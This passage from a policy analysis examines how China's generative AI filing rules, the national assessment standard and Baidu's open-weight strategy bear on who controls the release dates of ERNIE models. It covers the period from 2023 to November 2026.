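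The law gives Baidu little reason to follow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, although official guidance now acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted in Lim's article that discussion of AI risk in China would be "very much a government-driven thing". Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) supports his prediction, reporting that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not a research priority of their own. Some of the people Asia Society spoke to partly blamed US chip restrictions, which leave less computing power for testing.

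### The speeches of November 2026

Li gave two prominent speeches in November 2026, and the reports of both barely mention regulation or the safety of AI models. At Baidu World in Beijing on 12 November, he talked about how companies should reorganise their work around AI. He said the number of agents active daily inside Baidu had risen from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026). The article mentions neither regulation nor safety, although the 2024 commitments had singled out agents for study.

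Five days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in Shenzhen, Li warned of a financial bubble if companies could not turn AI into profit. On the same panel, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said safety would become a crucial challenge as robots spread, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026). Li's own reported remark on safety was that Baidu's driverless taxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers. He hoped more countries would open their roads to them, according to Eastmoney's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). He may have said more about safety than these short news reports include.

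## Who has set the dates of later releases?

Baidu has released several generations of ERNIE since August 2023, and there is no public sign that any of them waited for the CAC's approval as the first chatbot did. The filing system has since become more detailed, but a company seems to do most of the work for its first filing, which Baidu has already completed.

### What a company files now

In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare China's system with the British register of algorithms used in government. They classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval and find that it has split into two tracks. Companies file ordinary algorithms entirely online, but for a large model they must also deal with the CAC's local office in person.

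For the online part, a company submits identity documents, a security self-assessment and details of the product, such as its number of monthly users and its protections for young people. A company with a large model also submits its service agreement, its rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company then goes through several rounds of consultation and testing with the local office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for these rounds.

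Under the Guangzhou guide, the company gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one with them off, so that they can see the model's unfiltered output. If the model fails at the provincial stage, the company revises its documents or the model and tries again, but if it fails the national review, the company has to start the filing over. The guide sets no deadline for either stage.

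The standard for passing is much clearer than it was in 2023. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and Baidu, Alibaba's cloud unit and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. Zhang and colleagues class it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call it the benchmark for large-model filings in practice. Its reference method for assessing a model includes:

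- a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated every week
- at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to subversion to breaches of privacy
- a pass rate of at least 90 percent on a random sample of 1,000 or more of those questions
- refusal of at least 95 percent of the questions a model should refuse, and of no more than 5 percent of those it should answer

A model can therefore pass with up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. The limit on refusals is more surprising, because the questions a general chatbot should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroes. A model that changed the subject whenever politics came up, as Ernie Bot often did in 2023, would now risk failing.

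A company can run these tests itself before it applies, which should make approval easier to predict, though it still can't be sure of the result. In a recent Science paper, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba called for more transparency and more structured feedback from regulators, according to a summary on MEXC. They have an interest in easier approvals, but they also know the process firsthand. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. Their study relies on public documents, so it describes the system's design better than its daily practice.

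### What happens when a model changes

For a company with an approved chatbot, the rules on updates matter more than the rules on first filings. Pi and colleagues report that companies must notify the regulator within ten working days of a change to the information they have filed. The national standard also requires the provider to organise another security assessment itself after an "important" update. It does not define that term or require the provider to wait for an official answer before release. Assessors can later check that the company kept a record of each assessment.

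On the most natural reading of the rules, Baidu is allowed to put a new ERNIE model into Ernie Bot, test it internally and report the change afterwards. The CAC could still decide that a new generation is a new service, which would need a full filing, and no published rule clearly settles the question.

The CAC's own figures support the first reading. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 133 new filings of generative AI services completed in September and October 2026 and a change to only one existing filing. Reports of its two previous notices, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), mention 244 new filings in total and no changes. Chinese developers must have updated their models far more than once in those six months, so either most updates don't change the filed information,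 or companies file some of them as new services.

Some extensions do go through the regulator. In November 2026 Apple's AI service completed a filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The CAC may care more about new types of device than about a better model on existing ones.

### Two registers and their size

The CAC keeps two lists that are easy to confuse. By Pi and colleagues' count, the algorithm register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. Tencent had 33, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19, while 76 percent of the organisations had only one. The register also covers recommendation, search and other algorithms, so Baidu's 19 entries are not 19 approved versions of ERNIE. The CAC publishes the register in batches of Word documents, and readers have to add up the entries themselves, which may be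 why newer totals are hard to find.

The list of filed generative AI services is the one on which Ernie Bot needed a place, and its totals are more recent:

| Date | Services filed |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 |
| End of 2025 | 748 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first figure comes from China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and the second from *Institutionalising open source*, in the newsletter chinapolicy. The others are from the CAC notices. Another 955 apps that run on someone else's filed model had completed a lighter registration by the end of October 2026. The CAC completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, compared with eight in the first batch of August 2023. Approval has become routine, though the totals do not show how long each applicant waited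 or how many gave up.

### Baidu's releases since 2023

Baidu's main releases after the public opening fit its own calendar closely:

| Release | Date | Occasion | Reason Baidu gave for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.0 shown | 17 October 2023 | Baidu World conference | None reported |
| ERNIE 4.0 on sale | 1 November 2023 | Start of a paid plan | None reported |
| ERNIE 4.5 and X1; Ernie Bot free | 16 March 2025 | Two years to the day after Ernie Bot's presentation | Free access came "ahead of schedule" |
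| ERNIE 4.5 weights | June 2025 | None known | None reported; Li had said that openness helps adoption |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base weights | Early November 2026 | The week before Baidu World | None reported |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | The day before Baidu World | None reported |

There is no public record of a separate filing for any of the later releases. This is weak evidence that none was made, because the CAC publishes little and Baidu had no reason to publicize one. The timing of the releases is stronger evidence.

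Li showed ERNIE 4.0 47 days after Ernie Bot opened to the public. This time he put questions to it live on stage, and he told the audience it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). An algorithm filing normally took two to three months in 2023, so one that Baidu began after 31 August would probably not have been complete by the demonstration. It could just have been complete by 1 November, when subscribers got access for 59.90 yuan a month and the older model stayed free. Baidu may have used the two weeks between the demonstration and the launch to complete a filing with the regulator, or just to set up billing.

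The releases of spring 2025 are harder to reconcile with a full review of every version. Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 and X1, a reasoning model, on 16 March, and faster "Turbo" versions of both at its developer conference the following month. Baidu could have filed all four in advance, but a simpler explanation is that the Turbo versions counted as updates.

The phrase "ahead of schedule" referred to the price of Ernie Bot, not the clearance of a model. Still, by March 2025 Baidu had a schedule for its chatbot and could bring it forward, whereas in August 2023 Li could not give investors any date.

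Officials could still have influenced the timing of a model released at a conference. Baidu could get a model approved quietly and then wait for the conference to release it, in which case Baidu would choose the date but the state would decide how early it could be. But if approvals had often arrived late, some launches would probably have missed their planned events, and there is no report that any of these did.

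### Why Li changed his mind about open weights

For years Li argued that a company could make money from AI only by keeping its models closed. He repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", in the translation used by ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Baidu began publishing model weights with ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025.

In January 2025, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that was close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. On Baidu's earnings call in February, Li said DeepSeek had shown that opening a model's weights can greatly help its adoption. Competition was another reason. A monthly fee for Ernie Bot was hard to defend once a rival of that quality was free, and Baidu dropped the fee within two months of R1's release. ChinaTechNews reports that industry observers see Baidu's move to open weights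 as a direct response to competition, above all from DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes Baidu's turn from a closed strategy to releasing some of its flagship models.

The political mood also favoured openness. At China's annual parliamentary meetings in March 2025, Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360, praised DeepSeek's open-source strategy as important to China's rise in AI, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation*. Baidu therefore had little to fear from officials if it followed DeepSeek. There is no evidence that anyone in government told it to, and the commercial pressure was enough to explain the decision.

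By November 2026 Baidu was competing with DeepSeek by publishing model weights, as DeepSeek does. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion of them for each token. Baidu's published results put it ahead of a comparable DeepSeek model on programming tests but slightly behind on factual accuracy. A few days after releasing Flash Base, Baidu released the Preview, a version with further training, through its API. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported that Baidu plans to publish the Preview's weights too.

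### Does publishing weights need approval?

The Interim Measures probably don't apply to the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, because they cover only services to the public. Someone who downloads the model gets a file and must supply the computers to run it. The national standard defines a provider as one that offers a service through an interactive interface, an API "or other forms". That last phrase leaves some room to argue that a download counts, but a raw model for developers is very different from a chatbot.

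Zhipu AI and Baichuan published weights before the first batch of approvals, which also suggests that publishing weights did not require approval. According to MEXC's summary, the Science paper lists open-source AI among the exemptions from China's regulatory framework.

The exemption covers publishing model weights. Any company that runs a public chatbot on those weights, including the original developer, still has to file or register it. By this reasoning, Baidu could freely choose the release date for Flash Base. The Preview is less clear, since an API that outside customers can use may count as a public service. Baidu opened that API within about a week of publishing the base model, which left no time for a new filing in between. It must have relied on an existing filing, prepared a new one in advance, or judged that it needed none.

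### DeepSeek's earlier registration

DeepSeek first appears in the algorithm register in the batch of June 2024, seven months before it released R1. The entry most likely covered an earlier model, since there is no evidence that R1 existed in June 2024. The gap was therefore probably not a wait like Baidu's in 2023.

DeepSeek had only two entries by November 2025, despite its frequent releases. If the first entry was enough for R1, DeepSeek did much the same as Baidu has done since 2023, registering early and then releasing new models when they were ready. But the second entry's date is unclear, so that entry may have been for R1. DeepSeek's chatbot was also on the CAC's list of filed services by the end of March 2025, though the date it was added is unknown.

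### How scholars divide the control

Pi and colleagues give the state the larger role in setting release dates. They say a public service may not launch without a filing number, and companies that launch without one risk removal from app stores, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. Their best evidence is that officials can keep asking for changes while large models are being tested, with no clear legal limit. This account describes August 2023 very well but is less helpful for updates, for which the study finds only a duty to report within ten working days.

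In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan (2025) expect Beijing to keep moving between control and growth as its view of China's technology and economy changes. After ChatGPT's release, Beijing saw itself as behind and put economic stimulus first. After DeepSeek's success, China's leaders grew more confident, and the paper reports that they promised to create and improve AI laws while urging local governments to deploy AI faster. On this view, Beijing could take back the freedom over release dates that companies have had since 2023.

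Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, makes a similar point about open weights in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*. He argues that the government can certainly stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in releasing strong open models such as DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The government's power to stop a release is hard to dispute, but his conclusion holds only if officials reviewed each model before its release, or at least knew enough to object, and there is no public evidence of that.

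The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is among the best evidence that companies control their release dates. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. According to the article, one reason Beijing allows this is that open weights let Chinese government, financial and military users run models offline on classified data, with no foreign supplier able to cut them off. If that is right, companies have been free to choose their dates partly because the state also wanted the models released.

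Compliance Week reported that in August 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Baidu, which was not among the companies named, put the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on Hugging Face, an American site open to users abroad, three months later. Any limits that came out of the talks therefore did not stop Baidu from publishing a model of that size.
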